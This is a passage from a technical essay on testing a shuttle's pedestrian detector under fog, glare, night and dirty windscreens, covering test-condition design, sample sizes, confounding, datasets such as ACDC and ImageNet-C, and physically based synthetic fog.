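$$C(d) = C_0 \, e^{-\beta d},$$

where $C_0$ is the contrast in clear air and $\beta$ expresses the fog's density. Visibility is the distance at which only a fixed fraction of the contrast remains. The definition behind most modern visibility meters uses 5%, which makes $\beta$ about 3.0 divided by the visibility, while an older one uses 2%, which makes it 3.9. Under the first definition, a pedestrian 50 m away in fog with "100 m visibility" keeps 22% of their contrast, and under the second only 14%. The tester should therefore record the definition together with the figure.

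The unit also affects how to space the values. Visibilities of 400, 300, 200 and 100 m are evenly spaced in metres but not in fog density, because the step from 200 to 100 m adds twice as much density as the two steps before it combined. Clear air and visibilities of 300, 150 and 100 m give equal steps in density, at about 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 per metre.

Specifying glare takes at least three numbers: the sun's height above the horizon, its bearing relative to the camera's direction, and its intensity, for instance in lux on a surface facing the sun. These describe the cause of the glare, but the flare in the image also depends on the lens and the windscreen, so two vehicles side by side can record different amounts. For a requirement about the surroundings, it makes sense to set the sun's position and intensity and let the camera produce the flare. A tester comparing lenses might prefer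 to measure the stray light that reaches the sensor.

Night is harder to reduce to one value. Light on the road can also be measured in lux, but the level is much higher under a street lamp than between lamps. The relevant value for the shuttle is the light falling on the pedestrian. For sensor noise, the tester can set the amount of light and the camera's gain, which is measured in decibels.

Other factors have no agreed unit. Dirt on a windscreen could be measured as the percentage of the area covered, but a smear in front of the pedestrian does more harm than the same smear in a corner, and droplets bend light while dust scatters it. Visual clutter is even harder to measure. A tester can use a repeatable procedure, such as spraying a fixed mass of test dust on each square metre of glass, choose reference photographs for "low" and "high", or base the levels on how much alteration people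 tolerate. Only the procedure gives a scale with a definite halfway point.

Test values should include the edges of the required range. Abbaspour and colleagues include boundary analysis among their test methods but illustrate it with the size of the dataset, where 10,000 annotated images pass and 9,999 fail. For the shuttle, the more useful boundary to test is 100 m visibility. Images at 90 m would show whether the detector's performance falls gradually or sharply below that limit. Values inside the range matter too, because the worst result may not occur at an extreme. For example, a camera that switches exposure mode at dusk could perform worse in twilight than after dark.

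### Choosing combinations

Five factors with four values each give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. Before cutting these down, the tester needs to ask the operator what "fog, with the sun low ahead, and at night" means. All three cannot occur at once, so the phrase could mean three separate conditions, or it could include the more demanding combinations of fog at night and fog with a low sun.

*Pairwise coverage* is a common compromise. It requires every value of each factor to appear at least once with every value of every other factor. Two factors with four values form 16 pairs, so at least 16 rows are necessary, and for five such factors 16 are enough. This is one such set for the shuttle by day:

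| Visibility | Sun height | Sun's bearing | Windscreen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 40° | ahead | clean | 0 dB |
| 300 m | 40° | left | dusty | 6 dB |
| 150 m | 40° | behind | wet | 12 dB |
| 100 m | 40° | right | smeared | 18 dB |
| clear | 20° | left | wet | 18 dB |
| 300 m | 20° | ahead | smeared | 12 dB |
| 150 m | 20° | right | clean | 6 dB |
| 100 m | 20° | behind | dusty | 0 dB |
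| clear | 10° | behind | smeared | 6 dB |
| 300 m | 10° | right | wet | 0 dB |
| 150 m | 10° | ahead | dusty | 18 dB |
| 100 m | 10° | left | clean | 12 dB |
| clear | 5° | right | dusty | 12 dB |
| 300 m | 5° | behind | clean | 18 dB |
| 150 m | 5° | left | smeared | 0 dB |
| 100 m | 5° | ahead | wet | 6 dB |

Each of the 160 possible pairs of values appears exactly once, but the table contains only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values. It leaves out a sun at 5°, straight ahead, on a dusty windscreen, which drivers know is a very bad combination. The last row combines dense fog with a low sun ahead, but only through wet glass. If the detector fails there, the tester can't tell whether the water caused the failure.

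Pairwise testing comes from software, where one or two settings are often enough to trigger a fault. It may miss more faults in vision, because haze, dust and noise each remove some contrast, and a detector that copes with any two of them may fail with all three. Covering every combination of three values takes 64 rows, still far fewer than 1,024. A smaller option is to keep the 16 rows and add the combinations that seem risky based on the operator's advice or the hazard list.

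Some combinations are impossible. The sun's position is irrelevant at night, so night needs its own table, with street lighting in place of the two sun angles. In the daytime table, the camera's automatic exposure is unlikely to set a gain of 18 dB with the sun at 40°. Deleting the row with that pair would also remove the only test of a smeared windscreen in 100 m fog. The tester should instead mark the pair as forbidden in the program that builds the table, which then places the row's other pairs in different rows.

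Claims that a combination is impossible also need checking. Whether a camera can face a dazzling sun in dense fog, for example, depends on the depth of the fog, a factor that the table lacks. With the sun 5° above the horizon and 50 m of fog above the camera, the light travels about 570 m through fog, and less than a ten-millionth of the direct beam arrives. Shallow morning fog may reach only 8 m above the camera. The path is then about 92 m, and some 6% of the beam gets through, which is still dazzling. A criterion that covers every $s$ in $A$ includes rare combinations, even though their rarity makes them harder to photograph.

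### How many images per condition

One image per row would show very little. Suppose the tester collects 30 images for a condition, each with one pedestrian, and the detector finds 27 of them, or 90%. If the true rate is $p$ and the images are independent, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{30}} \approx 0.107,$$

or about 11 points either way. The upper end would be above 100%, a sign that the approximation is rough at this size. A better one, the Wilson interval, runs from 74% to 97%. The result is therefore compatible with a detector that misses one pedestrian in four and with one that meets a threshold of 95%. With 15 images, close to WildDash's minimum, the simple margin would be 15 points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 384 images per condition, which is roughly 6,100 for 16 conditions and 393,000 for all 1,024.

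Showing that a detector meets a threshold is harder than estimating its detection rate. To claim a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, the tester needs 59 images in a row without a miss, so a perfect score on 30 isn't enough. This test can also reject good detectors. One that truly finds 99% of pedestrians has a 55% chance of passing in a single condition, but less than one chance in 10,000 of passing in all 16. Using 181 images per condition and allowing up to four misses keeps the same confidence and raises that detector's chance of passing in all 16 to about 55%.

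Each value in the table appears in four rows, so pooling the rows for 100 m visibility gives 120 images, at 30 per row, and reduces the margin to about 5 points. However, the pooled figure covers four different sun positions and windscreens, so it can hide a poor result in one row.

These numbers all assume independent images. Thirty successive frames of one pedestrian are closer to one observation than to thirty. With 30 frames of each of 10 pedestrians, and a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same person, the 300 frames carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. The number of different people and places is therefore more informative than the number of frames.

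### Factors nobody thought of

A detector could meet every threshold in the table and still fail in a condition that nobody thought to list. The history of CV-HAZOP supports this objection. A year of systematic work produced 947 entries, and three years later there were about 1,500. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, some combinations of guide word and parameter contain only the word "MISSING". Zendel and colleagues never claimed the list was complete, and they planned to add lessons from tests and from systems in use.

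Schnitzer and colleagues accept that it is hard to argue that the list of conditions for their train is complete. They require a separate search for unknown conditions that reduce performance, and set a threshold for the images it finds. This is sensible, but the threshold is easiest to meet when the search is weak and finds only mild problems. The requirement would also need to specify how thorough the search must be.

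Another precaution is to vary the unspecified remainder $u$, which contains every factor missing from $s$. If all the images for a condition come from one street in one week, most of $u$ stays fixed and the test is unlikely to reveal the effect of an unlisted factor. Using images from many streets, seasons and cameras lets unlisted factors vary.

A random sample from the shuttle's own route serves the same purpose, so it is worth keeping one alongside the designed conditions. However, random sampling is a slow way to find rare conditions. If images are independent and one in 1,000 contains a given condition, the tester needs about 3,000 images for a 95% chance of including it at least once, and may overlook a single missed pedestrian among them.

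WildDash includes a different kind of safeguard, which Murschitz calls negative test cases. The team expects any algorithm to fail on these images, which may come from a blocked sensor or have scrambled colour channels, and a good system should mark the affected pixels as invalid. A detector that flags unusable input gives the shuttle a chance to stop, even when no tester foresaw the cause. This helps when the image is visibly ruined, but much less when an unlisted factor leaves the image looking normal and the pedestrian undetected.

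## Real photographs sorted or taken by condition

A tester with a table of test conditions needs images for each row. Fog in a real photograph is realistic because real air, a real lens and a real sensor produced it, but its thickness is difficult to know. The accuracy of a folder label such as "fog, 100 m" depends on the source of the figure, which may be a stranger's tag, a driver's memory or an instrument.

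### Searching existing images

The file of an existing photograph sometimes contains enough information to establish a condition. If it still records the time and position, a tester can shortlist low-sun images without opening them. For fog, the nearest weather station may have logged the visibility, but fog is patchy, so a reading from an airport 10 km away may not apply to the street in the picture. Someone who knows the street can often make a better estimate from landmarks. If a church 80 m away is faintly visible and a tower 150 m away is not visible at all, the visibility is roughly between those distances. This is precise enough to distinguish a visibility of 100 m from one of 300 m, but not from one of 120 m. Without such clues, the tester has only a tag assigned by a person or a machine's estimate of that tag.

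Existing datasets also contain few images of rare conditions. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) reports that the 10,000 images with pixel-level labels in BDD100K, a large driving dataset, include 765 with snow, 345 taken at night, 213 with rain and 23 with fog. At that rate, a tester would have to search about 167,000 images to find the 384 needed for a 3-point margin in a single foggy condition, and would still have to sort the results by visibility. Pooling several datasets helps only a little. The ACG benchmark, which *BTSeg* (2023) uses for testing, draws on four datasets and contains 121 foggy images. Some of its images combine conditions, such as rain at night.

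Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, removed combinations of nuisance factors from OOD-CV. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training images. The benchmark covers five factors: an object's shape, 3D pose and texture, the surrounding context and the weather. Its training images come from PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs whose objects have 3D pose labels. To find unusual images, the researchers searched the web for an object's name plus a word likely to bring up something odd, such as "car+hotdog". They dropped bottles and televisions because they couldn't find enough unusual examples for every factor, which left ten kinds of object.

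People then sorted the results by hand and discarded any image in which more than one factor was unusual, because if a classifier fails on an oddly painted car in a snowstorm, nobody can tell whether the paint or the snow was responsible. Five annotators spent more than 650 hours labeling the remaining 2,632 images, and at least two other people checked each annotation. Three annotators also removed any training images that were too similar to the test images. For shape and pose, the researchers also split PASCAL3D+ so that the shapes and poses in the test set did not occur in training.

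The main results are below. The classification score is the percentage of correct class names. The detection score is out of 100 and penalises both misses and false alarms, and the pose estimation score is the percentage of estimated poses within 30° of the true one.

| Task and model | Ordinary images | Shape | Pose | Texture | Context | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ResNet50 | 85.2 | 73.2 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.2 |
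| Detection, Faster R-CNN | 72.6 | 61.6 | 62.4 | 56.3 | 35.6 | 50.7 |
| Pose estimation, ResNet50 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 49.5 |

Weather hurt classification most, and unusual context hurt detection most. Zhao and colleagues conclude that detectors rely heavily on context and that the classifier doesn't. The claim about the classifier is less well supported, because they cropped each image to the object before classifying it, which removed most of the context. Training on strongly altered images (a method called AugMix) raised classification accuracy in unusual weather from 69.2% to 75.2% but did not improve it for unusual shapes.

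The researchers also tested pairs of factors, combining shape or pose with one of the other three. Unusual weather lowered the classifier's score by 16.0 points and an unusual pose by 11.4, but the two together lowered it by 35.4, which is 8 more than the sum. The combined loss exceeded the sum in 16 of the 18 combinations across the three tasks, though sometimes by less than a point. Adding up losses from single-factor images would therefore tend to overstate how well a detector handles combined factors. OOD-CV doesn't pair two weather or lighting conditions, so it gives no direct estimate for fog with a low sun.

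OOD-CV's annotators confirmed the condition, but only as the broad category "weather", so these images can show that bad weather reduces performance but not at what visibility the reduction begins. In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) enlarged the set to 7,983 web images and added occlusion as a sixth factor. They produced the occlusion by pasting people, animals and plants over 40–60% of the object. This gives more control than searching for occluded objects, but the resulting images are no longer unedited photographs.

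### Going out to meet the condition

Sakaridis and colleagues built the ACDC dataset, which contains 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night. They recorded several days of video in Switzerland, mostly in towns, and allowed only one of the four conditions in each recording, so the foggy drives took place by day without rain or snow. They kept only the stretches in which the condition was intense. Any two images from the same recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, which makes them more independent than successive frames.

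For every drive in a difficult condition, the team drove the same route again in clear daylight. A program matched the two GPS tracks as whole sequences, which works better on routes that cross themselves than matching each point to its nearest neighbour. Each foggy image has a *reference view*, a clear image taken from about the same place. The views match only approximately, and the traffic and pedestrians are different.

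The reference views helped with labeling. An annotator first labeled the difficult image on its own and left uncertain pixels blank. In the second stage, the annotator consulted the reference view and the original video, filled in what these made clear, and corrected mistakes. The dataset marks every pixel whose label changed between the two stages, so a tester can separately score the regions that people could not read. Labeling took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours for the whole set.

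The next table gives results for one network, DeepLabv3+, which assigns one of 19 classes to every pixel. The score for a class is the area where prediction and label overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. The first two rows show the average score over all classes. Cityscapes consists of street scenes in clear daylight.

| Training images and score | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
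| Cityscapes, all classes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC images of the same condition, all classes | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| ACDC images of the same condition, people only | 53.5 | 67.4 | 70.8 | 78.2 |

Night is the hardest condition overall, but fog is the hardest for recognizing people, who matter most for the shuttle. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that fog lowers contrast for distant people, who occupy few pixels. That fits the physics, but people may also have been further from the car on the foggy drives, and the scores alone can't rule this out.

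The reference views could help isolate the effect of fog, since they show the same places without it. But *BTSeg* reports that ACDC originally had segmentation masks only for the difficult images, so a tester would have to label the clear ones first. Sakaridis and colleagues also mounted the camera in front of the windscreen at night and in clear conditions, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. A comparison between a foggy image and its reference view therefore includes the effect of the windscreen as well as the fog.

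In ACDC, the people who made the recordings identified the condition. They were better placed to judge it than a web annotator because they were there, but they didn't publish the visibility for each image, so "intense fog" could mean 50 m or 200 m. On a fixed route, a roadside visibility meter would supply this figure cheaply. Waiting for the right weather is a bigger obstacle. A town might have ten mornings of 100 m fog in a year, and perhaps only one with a low sun shining through it.

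### Staging the condition

A fog chamber produces fog on demand, so testers do not have to wait for the weather. It is a long shed in which nozzles spray fine droplets until the fog reaches a chosen density. A transmissometer shines a beam across a known distance and measures how much light arrives. At 100 m visibility (by the 5% definition), 74% of the beam survives a 10 m path. An error of one percentage point in that 74% changes the calculated visibility by about 5 m, so the instrument's accuracy limits the test.

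A fog chamber's main limitation is its length. In a 30 m chamber, a pedestrian cannot stand 100 m from the camera. The tester can thicken the fog to 30 m visibility, so that a figure at the far end loses as much contrast as a person 100 m away in fog with 100 m visibility. But the closer figure appears more than three times too tall in the image, so the tester would have to replace it with a model about half a metre high. Rain chambers are similarly limited by their height. A large raindrop must fall roughly ten metres or more to approach its natural speed, and slower drops leave shorter streaks. Fog in a chamber is also lit by lamps rather than by the whole sky.

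Light and camera settings are easier to control than weather. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) set up a completely dark room with a large screen, two ceiling lamps and a camera under computer control. They displayed 2,000 pictures from the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet dataset and photographed the screen with the lamps on and with them off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. For the test half, they used all 27 combinations of three gain settings (ISO 250, 2,000 and 16,000), three exposure times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and three lens openings (f/5, f/9 and f/16). They also took five shots of each picture with automatic exposure. The control software sets and logs the camera values, so nobody has to judge them by eye.

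ResNet-50 recognised 86.3% of the original pictures. On the photographs, its accuracy averaged 50.2% across the 27 settings and reached 80.1% with the best one, but was only 32.2% with automatic exposure. The average has little practical meaning, because the brightest setting collects and amplifies about 160,000 times as much light as the darkest, and a well-designed camera would not use most of that range. The low accuracy with automatic exposure is more surprising, and Baek and colleagues attribute it to automatic exposure being designed for human viewers rather than for models. Another possible explanation is the dark room, since a camera that takes dark surroundings into account may overexpose a bright screen. DINOv2-g, a much larger model, scored 84.3% with automatic exposure, so the loss of accuracy also depends on the model.

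Training methods that improve accuracy on computed corruptions can fail to improve it on photographs taken under staged conditions. Two strong methods of altering training images raised ResNet-50's accuracy on computed corruptions from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the training images with photographs from the dark room raised the ImageNet-ES score from 49.6% to 55.8%.

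Pictures on a screen are poorly suited to testing the effects of lighting. The screen emits its own light, so switching off the lamps barely darkens the picture, and a flat picture casts no shadow. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest printed photographs or real objects instead. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced *ImageNet-ES Diverse*, which has 192,000 photographs and more kinds of lighting than ImageNet-ES. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains that these photographs show printed pictures under six light settings, where ImageNet-ES had two. A print does get darker when the lamp dims, but its shadows are part of the printed image. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) reports a pilot study that used scaled replicas of objects instead of prints. Each replica stayed in one place while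 the researchers changed the lamp's position and brightness and the exposure settings. They used the same crop for every photograph of an object, so differences in framing could not affect the comparison.

For the shuttle, sensor noise is the obvious condition to stage. A tester can put a mannequin in a dark hall, measure the light on its coat in lux, and step the camera's gain through the four values in the plan. A low sun is harder to stage, because the lamp has to be bright enough to imitate it and light the whole windscreen from one direction. It is probably easier to photograph the real sun from an empty road on a clear evening.

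### When something else changes with the condition

Suppose the shuttle's detector finds 90% of pedestrians in the day images and 65% in the night images. The obvious conclusion is that darkness costs 25 points. But the night drives used other roads, which were wider, so the pedestrians were further away:

| | Near pedestrians found | Far pedestrians found | Share of pedestrians who are near | Overall |
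|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Night | 85% | 60% | 20% | 65% |

The overall figures are weighted averages, $0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 70 = 90$ by day and $0.2 \times 85 + 0.8 \times 60 = 65$ at night. Night lowers detection by 10 points for both near and far pedestrians. The other 15 points of the overall drop come from distance, since detection is 25 points lower for far pedestrians and their share rises by 60 percentage points at night ($0.6 \times 25 = 15$).

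Distance is a *confounder* here, meaning something that affects the result and also differs between the conditions for reasons of its own. To remove its influence, the tester compares like with like and then averages the comparisons with fixed weights:

$$\text{effect of night} = \sum_d w_d \,\big[P(\text{night}, d) - P(\text{day}, d)\big],$$

where $d$ is near or far and the weights $w_d$ sum to 1. The result is a loss of 10 points whatever the weights, because the two differences happen to be equal. This is the arithmetic version of holding the content $c$ fixed while changing $s$.

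Confounding can hide a problem as well as exaggerate one. If the roads were swapped, so that 20% of the day pedestrians and 80% of the night pedestrians were near, the detector would score 75% by day and 80% at night, and darkness would seem to help.

The detector did score 65% at night, and the operator should act on that figure if the shuttle will run on those wide roads. On a route where 80% of pedestrians are near at night as well, the expected score is $0.8 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 60 = 80\%$. The cause of the drop also matters to whoever has to fix the detector, because better headlights could recover at most 10 of the 25 points, whereas a longer lens might recover some of the rest.

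Real benchmarks have the same weakness. According to Zhao and colleagues, the WildDash 2 service measures the effect of a hazard by comparing average performance on images with and without it, which is the raw gap. In their own extended benchmark, chairs, sofas and dining tables make up 22% of the objects in the ordinary test images but 6% in the weather images, because furniture is rarely outdoors. If furniture is harder to recognise than aeroplanes, a plain average understates the harm that weather does. Removing images with several unusual factors doesn't prevent this, because furniture doesn't count as an unusual factor.

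Adjustment requires data for every combination of lighting and distance. If the night drives had no near pedestrians, no formula could estimate how well the detector finds them at night. Having few pedestrians in a combination also makes the result less certain. Only 60 of the 300 night pedestrians are near, and only 60 of the 300 day pedestrians are far. If the two distances are weighted equally, the adjusted gap between day and night is 10 points, with a margin of about 8 either way.

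### Audits with a graph of causes

With two distances and two times of day, the tester can adjust by hand. A camera involves many more factors, which influence one another, so it is less obvious which ones to adjust for. Drenkow and colleagues use a graph to decide. Its nodes include factors such as lighting, exposure time, lens opening and ISO. An arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. Lighting, for instance, has an arrow to exposure time because the camera changes the exposure time in the dark. Other arrows run from the factors to the image, from the image to the model's answer, and from the answer to its score.

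The quantity they estimate is the *average causal effect* of a factor $V$ on the score $M$:

$$\mathrm{ACE} = \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V = \tilde v)] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V = v)].$$

The notation $do(V = v)$ means setting $V$ to $v$ by intervention, which deletes the arrows into $V$ and lets everything downstream respond. This differs from selecting the images in which $V$ happened to equal $v$. In the shuttle's case, selecting the night images brings in wide roads as well as darkness, whereas $do(\text{night})$ would darken the streets and leave the pedestrians where they were.

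The tester can use the graph to decide which other factors to hold constant. The tester needs to adjust for anything that affects both the factor being tested and the score, but adjusting for consequences of the factor is unnecessary and can distort the estimate. For example, darkness leads to longer exposures, which blur moving pedestrians. If the tester compared only night and day images with the same exposure time, the estimate would leave out that blur, even though it is part of the harm that darkness does.

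After choosing the adjustment factors $W$, Drenkow and colleagues train a regression model $\mu(w, v)$ to predict the score from the recorded factors. The model is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. For every image, they compare the model's predictions for $V = \tilde v$ and $V = v$, keeping the image's own values of $W$, and then average the differences. Applied to the shuttle with distance as $W$, this method would reproduce the 10 points.

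The researchers used their synthetic images to check the estimates against known effects. They drew ten random graphs, each with five image alterations such as blur, noise or reduced contrast, and gave each pair of alterations a 50% chance of being joined by an arrow. The severity of an alteration depended on the severities of those pointing to it. For each graph, they applied the alterations in sequence to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a process they call compositing. Because they controlled this process, they could carry out the intervention themselves. To do this, they cut the arrows into one alteration, fixed its severity, remade the images and measured accuracy.

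For the three classifiers tested, the estimated effect of raising a factor from severity 0 to 1 differed from the true effect by 0.8 to 0.9 points on average, and by close to 3 points at most. The true effect was typically a loss of about 5 points, so the method reliably separates serious factors from minor ones but may not rank two similar factors correctly.

The true effects show that testing one factor at a time can mislead. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, lowered ResNet50's score by 29.1 points on its own, but by only 6.3 to 12.5 points in the eight graphs that included it. Reduced contrast lowered the score by 14.1 points alone and by 23 to 28 in combination. A tester who ranked the two by their separate effects would get the order wrong for images that combine several defects. This may be partly because an already degraded image has less information for impulse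 noise to destroy, while low contrast makes other noise harder to see past.

Drenkow and colleagues also tested the effect of errors in the graph by adding or deleting up to four arrows at random and repeating the analysis. Extra arrows raised the average error by at most 0.04 points, since they mostly lead to needless adjustment. Missing arrows did more harm because they leave out adjustments that matter, but even four missing arrows added only about 0.4 points on average and 1.6 in the worst case. The researchers take this as evidence that the method tolerates mistakes. But a random graph of this kind has about five arrows, so deleting four removes most of them. If that hardly affects the result, the artificial domains probably contained little confounding. By contrast, leaving out one arrow in the shuttle example would add 15 points of error.

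Leaving out a factor altogether is the more likely mistake with real recordings, and none of the experiments tests it. If nobody recorded distance, the regression can't adjust for it, even if the graph is correct. A tester can at least work out how strong an unrecorded factor would need to be to explain a result. Suppose that after adjusting for distance, the detection rate is still 10 points lower at night. Pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars could account for the whole drop if their detection rate is 25 points lower and they are 40 percentage points more common in the night images, because $0.4 \times 25 = 10$. Someone who knows the roads can judge whether that is plausible.

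A condition can also have a small causal effect on a method that performs poorly. In a second set of experiments, Drenkow and colleagues used the program Blender to render scenes of simple objects under varying light, exposure and lens opening, and tested six methods that divide an image into separate objects. The two best methods, SPAIR and SPACE, had similar average scores, but changes in the imaging factors affected SPACE less. Another method, GENESISv2, was hardly affected by any factor but scored poorly throughout. To apply the shuttle's criterion, the tester would still have to compare the score under each condition with $\tau$.

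An operator who hasn't filmed yet can prevent much of the confounding rather than correct for it later. If the operator randomly assigns streets to day or night drives, then over enough drives the two sets will be similar in parked cars, road width and every unrecorded property of the streets. The operator can't assign fog at random, so the closest substitute is to drive the same streets again at the same hour on the next clear morning, with the camera in the same place behind the same glass.

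## Images altered or rendered by explicit formulas

Testers can't control when fog occurs, but a program can add it to a photograph taken on a clear day or render a foggy street from scratch. In both cases, the tester chooses the value of each factor and can read the code to see what that value does and what the code leaves out.

### Fifteen corruptions at five levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the best-known set of such formulas, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They altered ImageNet's validation photographs with 15 *corruptions* in four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severity levels, so one photograph yields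 75 altered versions.

A classifier's score on each corruption is the sum of its error rates over the five levels, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average of the 15 ratios is the *mean corruption error*. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so its errors on corrupted images were about three quarters of AlexNet's. On the original photographs they were 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), so the newer network lost much of its relative advantage on the corrupted images.

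This score suits its purpose of comparing classifiers on damage they hadn't trained on. It is less useful for checking a requirement, because it averages over 75 conditions and the levels have no physical units. For example, ImageNet-C's fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which draws a cloud-like pattern by repeatedly subdividing a grid and adding smaller and smaller random offsets. Each image gets its own pattern, and level 3 doesn't correspond to any visibility in metres. The highest level can also be too strong to use. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object, so nobody could reasonably expect a correct answer.

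### Fog

A formula with a unit has to start from what fog does to light. In each short stretch of air, droplets scatter some of the light from a pedestrian's coat out of its path to the camera, and scatter some daylight into that path. Let $\beta$ be the fraction lost per metre, as before, and let $A$ be the *airlight*, the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. The light $I$ then changes with the distance $r$ it has travelled as

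$$\frac{dI}{dr} = -\beta I + \beta A.$$

If the coat has brightness $J$ in clear air, the solution at distance $d$ is

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d},$$

where $t$ is the *transmission*, the share of the coat's own light that reaches the camera.

With $\beta = 0.03$ per metre, or 100 m visibility by the 5% definition, $t$ is 0.22 at 50 m. Suppose the coat has a grey level of 60, the wall behind it 111, and the fog 200. The coat becomes 169 and the wall 180, so the contrast falls from 51 grey levels to 11. The airlight brightens both by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. At 150 m the contrast would be 0.6 of a grey level, and rounding to whole numbers could erase it.

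Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), who later built ACDC, applied the formula to the Cityscapes street scenes in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*. Their Foggy Cityscapes has five versions, with $\beta$ at 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 m. The shuttle's operator asked for the fourth density.

A filter that ignores distance cannot reproduce this. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes fog by mixing the photograph with a smooth random pattern $M$ between 0 and 1:

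$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha \cdot 255\,M,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.8. If $\alpha$ is 0.78 and the pattern is even, every object keeps 22% of its contrast, which is right for 100 m fog only at 50 m. A pedestrian 5 m from the shuttle should keep 86%, and one at 100 m should keep 5%. The filter therefore hides the person whom the detector ought to find easily and reveals the one it could hardly be expected to find. It also darkens the picture wherever $M$ is near 0, which daytime fog doesn't normally do to a dark coat.

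#### Where the distance comes from

Most photographs don't record how far away each pixel is. Cityscapes was recorded with two cameras, so Sakaridis and colleagues could calculate depth by matching the left and right images, but the resulting depth maps had holes and gross errors. To repair the maps, they discarded depths for pixels whose colours disagreed between the two cameras and divided the image into about 2,000 small regions. They fitted a plane to the depths in each well-measured region, and gave each poorly measured region the plane of a nearby one with a similar colour. They then smoothed the transmission map, trying to keep its edges aligned with those in the photograph. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Automated Driving*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) criticise this smoothing for missing the boundaries between different objects, and use a later version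 of the dataset with a different filter.

Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, chose Depth Pro, which estimates depth from a single photograph, over Marigold-DC, which fills in the gaps between lidar measurements. Marigold-DC was more accurate on the KITTI driving dataset, with an average relative error of 5% against Depth Pro's 15%. But in an example frame it placed the sky 40 to 50 m away, where fog with 100 m visibility would let about a quarter of the blue through. Depth Pro placed the sky beyond 2 km, so the fog hid it, as it should. Depth Pro's errors still affect nearer objects. For a pedestrian at 50 m, a 15% error in distance has the same effect as changing the visibility from 100 m to 87 or 118 m.

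Simpler substitutes for depth cause larger errors. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) assumes that distance falls steadily from 160 m at the top of the image to zero at the bottom. If a nearby pedestrian's head were 40% of the way down the image and their feet 80%, the head would be treated as 96 m away and the feet as 32 m away. In fog with 100 m visibility, the head would keep 6% of its contrast and the feet 38%. The paper also gives the coefficient for 100 m visibility as 0.0375, but its own formula yields 0.030, and 0.0375 corresponds to a visibility of 80 m.

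Other methods estimate only relative depth, meaning which parts of a scene are further away and roughly in what proportion. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), which tests drone detection, acknowledges that its $\beta$ therefore has no unit and can't be compared between studies. *CD-COCO* (2023) scales its fog by each pixel's depth relative to the furthest point in the same image, so the back wall of a kitchen can receive as much fog as the far end of a street.

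#### Airlight, tone curves and shadows

The tester also has to choose the airlight. Programs often take it from the brightest part of the sky, but on a clear day that makes the fog blue. Fog droplets are large enough to scatter all colours about equally, so real fog is close to grey. Mohamed and Huang checked this on more than 2,000 real foggy images from *Seeing Through Fog* and ACDC. The average airlight was almost the same in red, green and blue, at about 0.64 of full brightness in one dataset and about 0.86 in the other. They therefore use a grey airlight within that range.

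A less visible mistake is to apply the formula directly to the values in an ordinary image file. The formula describes amounts of light, but file values are not proportional to light, because cameras apply a *tone curve* that brightens the shadows. A common approximation of this curve raises the light to the power 1/2.2. If 60, 111 and 200 are file values, the tester should convert them to light, add the fog and convert back. The contrast then falls from 51 grey levels to about 5. Adding fog directly to the file values leaves a contrast of 11, so the fog is much too weak.

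*Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) found the same discrepancy when estimating fog rather than rendering it. Its estimates of $\beta$ were always higher from processed pixel values than from light intensities, and it concludes that the model should be applied to light intensities. The drone-detection study *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) applies the formula to 8-bit values scaled to between 0 and 1. The scaling changes the range but leaves the tone curve in place.

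A program that adds fog to a photograph keeps the original lighting, even when its calculation is correct. Most Cityscapes scenes have a clear sky and sharp shadows, and the shadows remain under the added fog. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only scenes with an overcast sky in which the program had taken the airlight from a pixel labeled as sky. Of the 3,475 images with detailed labels, 550 (about 16%) met both conditions. A tester who wants fog images for the shuttle can avoid sharp shadows by filming the route on an overcast day.

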